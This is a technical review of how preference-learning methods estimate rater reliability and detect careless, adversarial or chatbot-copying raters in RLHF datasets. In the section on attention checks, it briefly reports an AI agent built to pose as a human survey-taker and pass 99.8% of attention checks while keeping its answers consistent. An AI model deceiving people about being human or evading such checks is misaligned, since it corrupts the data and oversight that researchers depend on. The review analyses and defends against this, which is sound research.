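Neither form describes in much detail how a rater goes wrong. Shejole and colleagues describe a variant called FactorBT, in which a rater who is not judging the items may instead respond to irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left of the screen. Each rater also has a single sharpness value for all topics, which, like a confusion matrix, averages over the rater's strong and weak subjects. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which sharpness can vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

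### Why the scale needs a convention

Sharpness (β) and scores appear only as a product, so the data can't determine the size of either one. If we double every score and halve every β, each probability stays the same. A β of 0.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to other raters in the same fit, where it means the rater is half as sharp as someone with a β of 1. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by shifting the scores to average zero, rescaling them to a root mean square of 1, and rescaling every β inversely to keep the probabilities unchanged.

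The sign is still undetermined, because reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Crowd-BT, so does reversing the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η. This is the same flipping problem as with Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the usual solution is again to assume that most raters are sound.

When that assumption fails, Crowd-BT can produce a nearly reversed ranking. In simulations by Chen and colleagues where the average η was 0.33, it put only 11% of pairs in the right order. This rose to 90% when they set each rater's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers. A few known answers can therefore help more than thousands of extra comparisons, because comparisons alone cannot determine whether the ranking is reversed.

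Shejole and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, every local optimum of their method's update step for scores and sharpness is close to the best possible one. But the proof assumes that any two items may be compared, with pairs and raters drawn uniformly at random. Preference datasets compare only responses to the same prompt, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

### Rating the voters in a chatbot arena

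Chatbot arenas fit the theory better. In Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to rank the chatbots. Each chatbot has one score and appears in hundreds of contests, so different voters judge the same chatbots even if no two ever ask the same question.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a sharpness parameter for each voter, called ability, to the Elo formula that arenas borrowed from chess. The abilities must add up to 1, which fixes both the scale and the sign. Without this rule, two of five runs from random starting points produced one ranking, and the other three produced its exact reverse.

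One test of the model used Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. The full dataset contains 33,000 conversations from 13,000 IP addresses, but the test included only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 votes. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, rose slightly from 0.749 to 0.758, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.007 on each figure. The reduction to 42 voters is probably more important than this improvement, because hardly anyone in a public arena votes often enough for this kind of estimate.

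The team also corrupted the votes of up to half the voters. Flagging voters with negative ability identified the corrupted ones with an F1 score of about 90%, which combines the share of corrupted voters caught with the share of flagged voters who were corrupted. However, the "random" corruption changed every win into a tie or a loss, which made voters systematically contrary. Someone who clicked at random would have an estimated ability near zero, and it would be negative only about half the time.

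Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that arenas could warn or exclude voters with low ability and reward the others in proportion to their ability. This seems risky to me because it would reward people for voting as they expect others to. A programmer who only asks coding questions may also have good reason to rank the chatbots differently from other voters, and a model with one score per chatbot would treat that difference as low ability.

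### Raters with few labels

Sharpness estimates are erratic for raters who have judged few comparisons. If every score gap is one point, a rater who picks the higher-scoring response in three of four comparisons gets a β of 1.1, and one who picks it in all four gets an infinite β. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls such estimates towards the population average, as the hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene does.

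Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to 1,394 PRISM participants, who had scored responses from 0 to 100. For each person he fitted a straight line that converts a shared reward model's output into that person's scores. The line's slope plays the role of sharpness, and its starting height captures how generous the person is. The final estimate gives the person's own slope the weight

τ² / (τ² + V)

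and the population slope the rest. Here τ² is the variance of true slopes between people, and V is the error variance of this person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between them.

With one line fitted to all raters, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater cut it to 23.7, and shrinkage cut it further to 23.3. Part of this gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's outputs, because it came from learning which raters give high marks in general. That information is useless for comparisons, because a rater's generosity applies to both responses and cancels out.

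The model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly with or without the personal lines, because a line with a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. Similarly, once the scores are fixed, a positive sharpness β affects how confidently we predict a rater's choice, but not which choice we predict. Sharpness can improve a reward model only by changing how much each rater's labels count while the scores are being fitted.

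### RE-PO: weighting each label by the chance that it is correct

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Crowd-BT idea to chatbot training. The language model being trained replaces the scores. For DPO, it gives a probability p that the response marked as chosen is truly better, and each rater has a reliability η, the probability that their label is correct.

Training starts with η = 90% for everyone. For each label in a batch, RE-PO first computes the probability that the label is correct, given both the rater's record and the model's current view of the two responses:

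w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

It then updates the language model with a loss that counts the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w:

loss = −[w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

Finally, it moves each rater's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of that rater's labels in the batch. The cycle repeats with the next batch.

Cao and colleagues write that training flips towards the rejected response as w approaches 0. Their formulas don't support this for a rater with η above 50%. The pull on the score difference is proportional to w − p, and for such a rater w is always larger than p, so the pull still favors the chosen response. Only its strength changes, as these values for η = 90% show.

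| Model's probability for the chosen response (p) | Probability that the label is correct (w) | Pull in plain DPO (1 − p) | Pull in RE-PO (w − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Plain DPO gives the most weight to the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. RE-PO gives these labels little weight, which helps if they are mistakes but hurts if they are correct and the model is wrong.

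One label with a w of only 0.037 came from a task that asked for a topic number and nothing else. Both responses gave the correct number, 13, with a short explanation, but the low weight looks right because the chosen response then invented more problems and solved some of them incorrectly.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimate η converges to a rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice, the model is still learning those preferences from the same labels, so η measures how well a rater agrees with the model. The estimates did follow the true values closely when the team treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added artificial errors. On MultiPref, most raters' estimates were close to 100%, with a tail of much lower values. The main peak moved when the team changed the starting value, so the estimates are better read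 as a rough ranking of raters than as accuracies.

The team measured the effect on chatbots with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a version of GPT-4. With MultiPref data, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B, after adjusting for the judging model's bias toward long answers.

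The largest gain in win rate, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B, came from a dataset with no rater information. RE-PO treated all its labels as coming from one rater, so η was a general error rate. The gain also depended on the starting value for η, and at three other values the win rate was about 31%. RE-PO still beat the standard versions of all four training methods on both models. In six of the eight cases, it also beat label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain. RE-PO is a useful defense against bad labels, but these results don't show that its gains come from telling raters apart.

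### RGPO: Dawid-Skene before training

RGPO, the method that Huang and colleagues proposed in July 2026, estimates reliability before training begins. It relies on overlap instead of shared scores and works as follows:

1. Convert every judgment to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie.
2. Fit a Dawid-Skene model with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater.
3. Give each comparison its most probable label, and discard those labeled as ties.
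4. Calculate each rater's reliability q as the average of the three diagonal entries in the confusion matrix.
5. Measure how strongly the raters who took a side agree, counting each vote in proportion to q.
6. Multiply the comparison's DPO loss by a weight that rises with this agreement.

For step 5, let P be the q-weighted share of votes for response A. The agreement s is 1 minus the entropy of the split, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one:

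s = 1 + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

weight = (tanh(s / λ) + 1) / 2

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives an evenly split comparison a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one a weight of 0.88. An even split therefore counts for 57% as much as a unanimous vote, although the paper describes the weight of contentious pairs as minimal. In one of the paper's examples, four raters split two to two over advice on keeping food warm, and the pair stayed in the training set with response A as the winner.

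Rater reliability has even less influence on the weight. Most MultiPref raters have a q between 0.5 and 0.8. The weight is 0.66 when three raters with a q of 0.8 outvote one with a q of 0.5, and 0.53 when three at 0.5 outvote one at 0.8.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the score of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Across two datasets, two language models and three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores. One exception was Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, whose Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement across all benchmarks is slightly too strong. Some of the largest gains only partly reversed losses from the original training method. On HelpSteer2, a training method called SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to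 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%.

### Where RGPO's gains come from

Huang and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn, using DPO, Llama-3-8B and MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the Dawid-Skene labels. The weights didn't help without them and added about one point with them. Even that gain is uncertain, because Arena-Hard scores ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% across six values of λ with no clear trend. The best AlpacaEval 2 score, 39.1%, came at λ = 3, where the weights are nearly equal (0.5 to 0.66).

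The Dawid-Skene step changes the data mainly by finding more ties. Simple vote counting made 12% of MultiPref comparisons ties, and RGPO made it 29%. Since both versions discard ties, RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs where plain DPO used 9,177. (Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with more efficient training, but the 19% saving in time matches the 19% reduction in data.)

Most of RGPO's benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs. When the team removed only the 4% of judgments that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses, the Arena-Hard score rose to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's. A fairer test would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes regardless of who cast them.

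Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to raters with very few labels. A low score therefore often reflects a lack of data about the rater rather than carelessness, a problem that shrinkage would have helped with.

Averaging the diagonal also gives accuracy on ties a third of the weight in a rater's score. A rater who always identifies the better response but never calls a tie scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, barely above the MultiPref average of 0.65. A rater who ignores the responses scores 0.33, so their vote in step 5 counts half as much as the first rater's. In the Dawid-Skene model itself, their vote would have no influence.

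The paper also says that the scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, so that raters who judge many ambiguous pairs are not unfairly penalized. This is only partly true. The tie category separates out some ambiguous pairs, but Dawid-Skene treats the remaining pairs alike, whether one response is slightly better or clearly better. A rater who happens to get more of the close pairs will therefore look less reliable.

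The HelpSteer2 experiment is an accidental test of whether rater identity matters, because its "raters" are positions in a list. Their reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but some comparisons have six votes and others five, so this spread may partly reflect which responses received an extra rating. RGPO still raised Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard score from DPO's 35.0% to 36.7%. Like RE-PO's success with a single imaginary rater, this suggests that much of the improvement doesn't depend on knowing who the raters are. Retraining on MultiPref with shuffled rater IDs would measure how much of it does depend on that, but neither team reports trying this.

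## Can the models detect careless raters?

The simplest kind of careless rater reads some comparisons and clicks at random on the rest. A company can't tell from a single click whether the rater read the comparison, so it has to estimate how often the rater clicks at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how many checks this estimate requires in *How Humans Help LLMs*.

In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and flips a coin on the others:

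P(rater prefers A to B) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2

Here p is the share of attentive raters who would prefer A. This model is Crowd-BT with a new meaning for η. A rater who attends to 80% of comparisons guesses on the other 20%, and half of those guesses match the choice the rater would have made when paying attention, so Crowd-BT would give this rater a reliability of 90%.

But Crowd-BT also gives low scores to careful raters with unusual tastes, so Liu, Wang and colleagues study two other checks. The company can compare a rater's labels with an expert's, or show the rater the same comparison twice.

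### Checking raters against experts

The chance that a rater agrees with the expert is

P(agreement) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how firmly attentive raters and the expert lean the same way. It is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), where p_e is the chance that the expert prefers A. If everyone always makes the same choice, c is 1. If opinion is evenly split on every pair, c is 0 and the check reveals nothing.

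Suppose attentive raters and the expert each pick the more popular response 75% of the time, so that c is 0.25. A fully attentive rater agrees with the expert on 62.5% of comparisons, a rater who attends to 80% of them agrees on 60%, and someone who always clicks at random agrees on 50%. Because the first two rates are so close, it takes about 2,500 checks to tell those raters apart with a 10% risk of error either way. It would still take about 520 if the expert always picked the more popular response.

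Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculate a best case, in which the checker knows the value of p for every pair. For three of four real datasets, the checker still needs 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of that work, so the company could just as well have the expert do the labeling.

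Low agreement is also hard to interpret. The 50 participants in *Aligning to Illusions* matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If we treat those labels as the expert's, the formula gives cη = 0.12. The participants might have been fully attentive to pairs that divide people almost evenly, or they might have read only one pair in eight on a dataset where everyone agrees.

### Checking raters against themselves

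When a rater sees the same comparison twice, the chance of two matching answers is

P(same answer) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

The formula is the same, with 1 − δ in place of c, where δ measures how inconsistent an attentive rater is. At δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater gives the same answer 95% of the time, and one who attends to 80% of comparisons does so 86% of the time. This gap is much easier to detect, as these approximate numbers of checks show for c = 0.25, δ = 0.1 and a 10% risk of error either way.

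| Raters to tell apart | Expert checks | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attentive or always clicking at random | 100 | 7 |
| Fully attentive or attending to 80% | 2,500 | 65 |

Repeats also don't penalize raters with unusual tastes, since the formula doesn't use anyone else's labels. But the advantage depends entirely on δ being small. Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed values for δ and simulated the repeats instead of asking people to label items twice.

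A small δ means that people disagree with each other but rarely change their own answers. If each attentive rater makes a new choice every time, with a 75% chance of picking the more popular response, a rater's two answers to the same question match with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. This equals the agreement rate with the expert, so repeats are no better than expert checks in that case.

The formula also assumes that a rater who attends to a comparison the first time will attend to it the second time. If lapses are independent, a rater with perfectly steady preferences who attends to 80% of comparisons gives matching answers 82% of the time, not the 90% the formula predicts. A company applying the formula to that 82% would conclude that the rater attends to only 64% of comparisons.

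Repeated comparisons can miss careless raters who don't click at random. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one will pass every repeat. A rater who always clicks on the left will pass too, unless the company swaps the two responses the second time.

### Paying for attention

Liu, Wang and colleagues then ask how a company should use these checks to set pay. In their model, the company can't directly observe a rater's attention, η, and each rater chooses η by weighing expected pay against effort. The benchmark is what the company would gain if it could see η and pay for it.

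One kind of contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, and another pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough of them. With n checks, the company's shortfall from the benchmark shrinks like 1/n under proportional pay, which is provably the best rate any contract can achieve, and like 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to 25% of its previous size under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus.

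The shortfall arises because a careful rater can fail a few checks by chance, and raters who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that. Averaging over many checks reduces the risk quickly, whereas an all-or-nothing bonus leaves more of it. If raters didn't mind risk, proportional pay would reach the benchmark with any number of checks. Better checks also help. In the example above, a single repeat gives the company as much information about a rater with 90% attention as 36 expert checks do.

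These results concern how fast the shortfall shrinks, so they don't show which contract is better when there are few checks. A bigger problem is that raters in this model choose only how often to pay attention, while real raters could also take a shortcut, such as always preferring the longer response. Paying for consistency would reward a rater who did that as much as the most careful rater, for much less work.

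### What random labels cost

How much a company should spend on keeping raters attentive depends on how much harm careless labels do. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's choices as correct, flipped some of them, and trained a small language model on the resulting labels with DPO. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than its answers from before this training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of labels were wrong.

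Those percentages are the share of labels that are wrong. A random guess is wrong only half the time, so raters would have to guess on 60% of comparisons to make 30% of the labels wrong.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were replaced at random, 75.7% when half were replaced, and 53.2%, which is close to chance, when all were replaced.

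In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu argues that accuracy hides the damage done by wrong labels. Swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels wrong for a small reward model, and with 33% wrong for a larger one. This is less alarming than it sounds, because wrong labels should shrink the gap. If 90% of careful raters prefer a response and 16% of labels are flipped, only 77% of the labels favor it, and the best-fitting gap drops from 2.2 points to 1.2, which still ranks that response higher.

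Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Careless mistakes probably fall mostly on close pairs, since even a tired rater can spot an obvious winner. Experiments that flip labels evenly across pairs may therefore underestimate the harm.

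Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a flipped label vary from pair to pair. They estimate it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the language model, and the gap between the scores it gives them. The paper reports that in tests with artificially flipped labels, plain DPO's performance fell rapidly while this method's stayed stable. Real carelessness surely depends on both the rater and the difficulty of the pair, but this method has no term for the rater and the coin-flip model has none for difficulty.

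### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked how consistent real raters are by looking for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same thing twice. Some PRISM participants happened to type the same prompt more than once, and in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) differed by that much.

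Many of these differences may be reasonable. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with similar embeddings can still deserve different scores. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two responses weren't identical. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differ in harmfulness. In one pair, both prompts ask about household objects that people use to injure themselves, but only one adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. A careful rater might well give that prompt a lower score.

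A cleaner figure comes from the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, where ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. But one wording of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems scored 15 points higher on average than the other, so raters may have seen a real difference between them.

The paper's appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, but this is probably a mistake. In each PRISM conversation, the participant first scores up to four responses to the same prompt side by side. Pairing these responses within each of the 8,011 conversations would produce up to about 48,000 pairs. If most of the 43,933 pairs arose this way, the 55% mainly shows that participants liked some responses better than others, which is what they were asked to report.

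The strongest evidence is 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled view.

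They inferred these causes from the content without asking the raters, and inattention would explain the "Hello" scores just as well. The context might too, since a plain greeting may earn a low score next to a warmer one. The 44 cases prove that δ isn't always small, but they can't show how often people repeat their scores accurately, because they include only repeats with large differences.

### Why filtering isn't neutral

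Ghafouri and colleagues switched to a different measure to study the effects of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variation in each person's ratings within a theme to the variation in a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone whose ratings vary as much within themes as across them counts as inconsistent.

The more inconsistent half of the raters rated content 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half did. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

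Some of this link is probably built into the measure. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. A strict rater who gives all five 100 has no spread, while one who scores them 40, 60, 75, 90 and 100 has a lot. The second rater looks less consistent but may have read the prompts more carefully. Comparing each rater's spread within themes to their overall spread doesn't remove the problem, because a rater who gives every harmful prompt 100 and every harmless one 0 still varies little within themes.

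The headline results also need correcting. The abstract says that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves' averages. Dropping one half shifts the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points. The abstract also says that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulations of five-rater panels, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half took part and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts (28 of 150). If so, filtering alone flips about 11%. A fair comparison would also measure how many verdicts change by chance when a random half of the raters is dropped.

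Still, a company that removed the less consistent half of these raters would end up with stricter harm labels, whether or not those raters were careless. Nobody has shown that this would produce a better chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model, and they describe the benefit of filtering as an open question.

A company couldn't screen these people out in advance either, because age, education, politics, religion and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The raters also didn't split into a good group and a bad group. In the statistical model for PluriHarms, stable differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variation in inconsistency that remains after allowing for those traits, while differences between themes account for about 51%. This is a problem for every model that gives each rater a single reliability score, because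 inconsistency depends mostly on the topic.

Planned repeats would give better evidence than any of this. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Under the coin-flip model, 15 to 20 repeats are more than enough to catch a rater who always clicks at random, but too few to distinguish a rater who pays attention 80% of the time from one who always does. The average MultiPref rater made 184 judgments, so that many repeats would be 8% to 11% of their work.

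### Attention checks and AI-written answers

Companies often rely instead on attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer or an instruction such as "choose the second response". These checks catch people who never read anything. But a rater who reads half the tasks and guesses on the rest passes a two-option check 75% of the time, and passes three in a row 42% of the time. Raters may also recognize a check and concentrate only on that question. Ghafouri and colleagues state that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but give no figures.

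AI makes these checks much weaker. In a 2025 PNAS paper, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent he built to take online surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The agent also kept track of its earlier answers to stay consistent, so repeated items might not catch it either.

Agreement with other raters would be no better a test, because a rater who pasted every task into a chatbot could easily look more reliable than one who did the work. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and AI models the same long rulebooks for labeling harmful conversations. On nonviolent crime, three people were not unanimous on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three AI models. The gaps were much smaller for harassment and hate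 speech. The comparison favors the models somewhat, because the team had revised the rulebooks on other data until AI models stopped disagreeing.

AI models can also be better than people at noticing a swapped choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, nine of 15 models almost never accepted a false statement about which response they had chosen, whereas the human participants missed most swaps. The models could see their earlier answers, so their success reflects access to a record more than care. An AI system answering for a rater would often have that record too. If many raters used the same chatbot, their errors would also coincide, as they do when raters copy each other.

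### Careful experts who disagree

Raters can disagree without being careless. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed most about responses to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to ADHD.

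Raters agreed least on "boundaries", which covers how clearly the AI explained its limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Rater C's average was 2.1, compared with 3.8 for Rater A.

A filter for careless work could easily flag Rater C, since giving nearly everything the same score is a typical sign of not reading. A Dawid-Skene model would give Rater C's votes on this factor almost no weight, as it would a spammer's. Showing raters the same items twice wouldn't help, because someone who always clicks 2 and someone who applies a strict rule would both answer consistently.

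In an interview, Rater C said that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are reasonable, but neither psychiatrist would agree with the average of their scores.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies. The evidence is good on boundaries but weaker overall. They interpret Rater C's high scores on the harm factors as consistent strictness, taking higher scores to mean more harm. But elsewhere they say that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean Rater C found the responses safer than the others did. Their measure of agreement also counts differences in leniency as disagreement, although these would cancel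 out if the psychiatrists had compared pairs of responses. The swapping experiment showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so an interview alone can't prove that a rater followed a rule.

Rater C's rule is specific enough to test, though. If most of the 28 responses that didn't get a 2 scored higher and contain the reminder, and most of the 332 that did get a 2 lack it, then Rater C was reading carefully.

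## Can the models detect adversarial raters and raters who copy one another?

A rater who deliberately distorts a preference dataset can do more harm than a careless one, because their false labels all push in the same direction. A lone rater who reverses every answer is easy to detect, but a group that gives identical answers can make the honest raters look unreliable. A rater who lies only about a few topics, or who exaggerates a real preference to move the result, may look normal.

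### Reversing every answer

A rater who always picks the worse response is easy to handle, since Dawid-Skene and Crowd-BT both flip such a rater's votes and use them as evidence.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this into a score. If a is the chance that a rater picks response A when A is better, and b is the chance that they pick B when B is better, then

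score = (a + b − 1)²

A rater who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 10% of the time both score 0.64. A rater who clicks at random scores 0, and so does one who always clicks A, even if A is better in 80% of the pairs and the rater is therefore right 80% of the time.

Their algorithm fits a Dawid-Skene model while pulling every rater's score towards 0, and it learns from the data how strong the pull should be for each rater. It then drops the raters with the strongest pull and refits the model to the rest. It keeps reversers but flips their votes.

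*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a pool of 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool. A weighted majority vote did worst, and became less accurate than a plain majority vote when saboteurs reached about 30%. Even the better methods' results varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs grew.

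An honest rater who consistently wants the opposite of what most people want would produce the same pattern as an adversarial rater. Flipping the honest rater's votes would count them in favor of the responses that person rejected.

### Three copies against five honest raters

Suppose five honest raters each pick the better response 70% of the time, independently. Three other raters all give the same answer every time, and that answer is unrelated to which response is better. A majority vote among the five honest raters would be right 84% of the time, but including the other three lowers this to 67%.

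Dawid-Skene does even worse, because it assumes that raters' errors are independent. The model allows two explanations of these votes, which we can compare by their average log-likelihood per comparison. A number closer to zero means a better fit.

In the correct explanation, the hidden answer is the better response, the honest raters are 70% accurate, and the trio are guessing. The honest votes contribute −3.36. Each guesser adds log(1/2), or −0.69, because the model treats the three as guessing separately. The total is −5.44. The fit is poor because the three agree every time, while separate guessers would all agree on only a quarter of comparisons.

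In the wrong explanation, the hidden answer is always the trio's vote. The trio then appear perfectly accurate, so their votes add nothing to the log-likelihood once the hidden answer is known. The hidden answer contributes −0.69, as does each of the five honest raters, who now appear to be guessing. The total is −4.16.

On average, the wrong explanation makes the votes on each comparison about 3.6 times as probable as the correct one does. Over ten comparisons the factor is nearly 400,000, so collecting more data only raises the probability that the model assigns to the wrong explanation.

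The EM algorithm also reaches this explanation from its usual starting point, the majority vote, which matches the trio on 82% of comparisons but each honest rater on only 64%. At those accuracies, the trio's three votes outweigh the five honest votes. One more round moves the accuracy estimates to 97% and 52%, and they settle at 100% and 50%. The model's final labels are then right only half the time. Raykar and Yu's score, applied to this fit, would be 1 for each member of the trio and 0 for each honest rater, so a filter based on it would remove the honest raters.

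More accurate honest raters help. If they were 90% accurate, the wrong explanation would still fit better, at −4.16 against −4.37, but EM would stop at the correct one, because it is a local optimum and the majority vote would start EM close to it.

### Raters who use the same AI tool

Three raters who have never met would leave the same pattern as the trio if they pasted every task into the same chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site used language models for a summarization task. A chatbot's choices would usually be better than chance, unlike the trio's, but Dawid-Skene could still score these raters as perfect.

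Using different chatbots is only a partial remedy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. It uses a formula from survey statistics, in which n raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. Established ways of combining votes could not close the gap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to shared training data, model families and later training as reasons why AI judges make the same mistakes.

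Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a way to detect raters who copy a chatbot. The company asks a popular chatbot to label some of the comparisons. Each pair of raters then gets a score, which is how often they agree on the same comparison minus how often their answers match on two different comparisons that the chatbot labeled the same way. Two raters who copy the chatbot match every time in both cases, so they score 0. If the chatbot's answers are unrelated to the truth, two honest raters with 70% accuracy agree on 58% of shared comparisons and match on 50% of different ones, so they score 0.08.

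This score rewards raters only for information that the chatbot doesn't already provide. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time, the same honest pair would score 0.05 and would need many shared comparisons to stand out from the copiers. With a perfect chatbot, the pair would score 0.

The team checked the method's assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. After allowing for the model's label, people's answers were more strongly related to each other than separate answers from the same model were. This difference is enough for the method to catch raters who copy some answers and do honest work on the rest. But the model's separate answers were usually still related, so the method can't guarantee catching raters who mix their own judgments with the model's in a more calculated way. The method works best if the company queries the same model the raters use.

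### Modeling the copying

The more direct remedy is to drop the independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of raters that makes them more or less likely to vote alike for a given true answer. (Ising models were first used in physics to describe neighboring magnets that tend to line up.) If these terms are the same for both possible true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between raters. If the terms differ, the amount of agreement also gives evidence about the answer. The method beat classical ones in tests with six AI judges on relevance, toxicity and summary quality.

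EBCC, a method described in *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020), splits each true answer into subtypes and lets raters behave differently in each. In the example, the subtypes could be "A is better and the trio say A", "A is better and the trio say B", and so on. Such a model can reach −4.06 per comparison, higher than −4.16, so it would recover both the honest raters' answer and the trio's.

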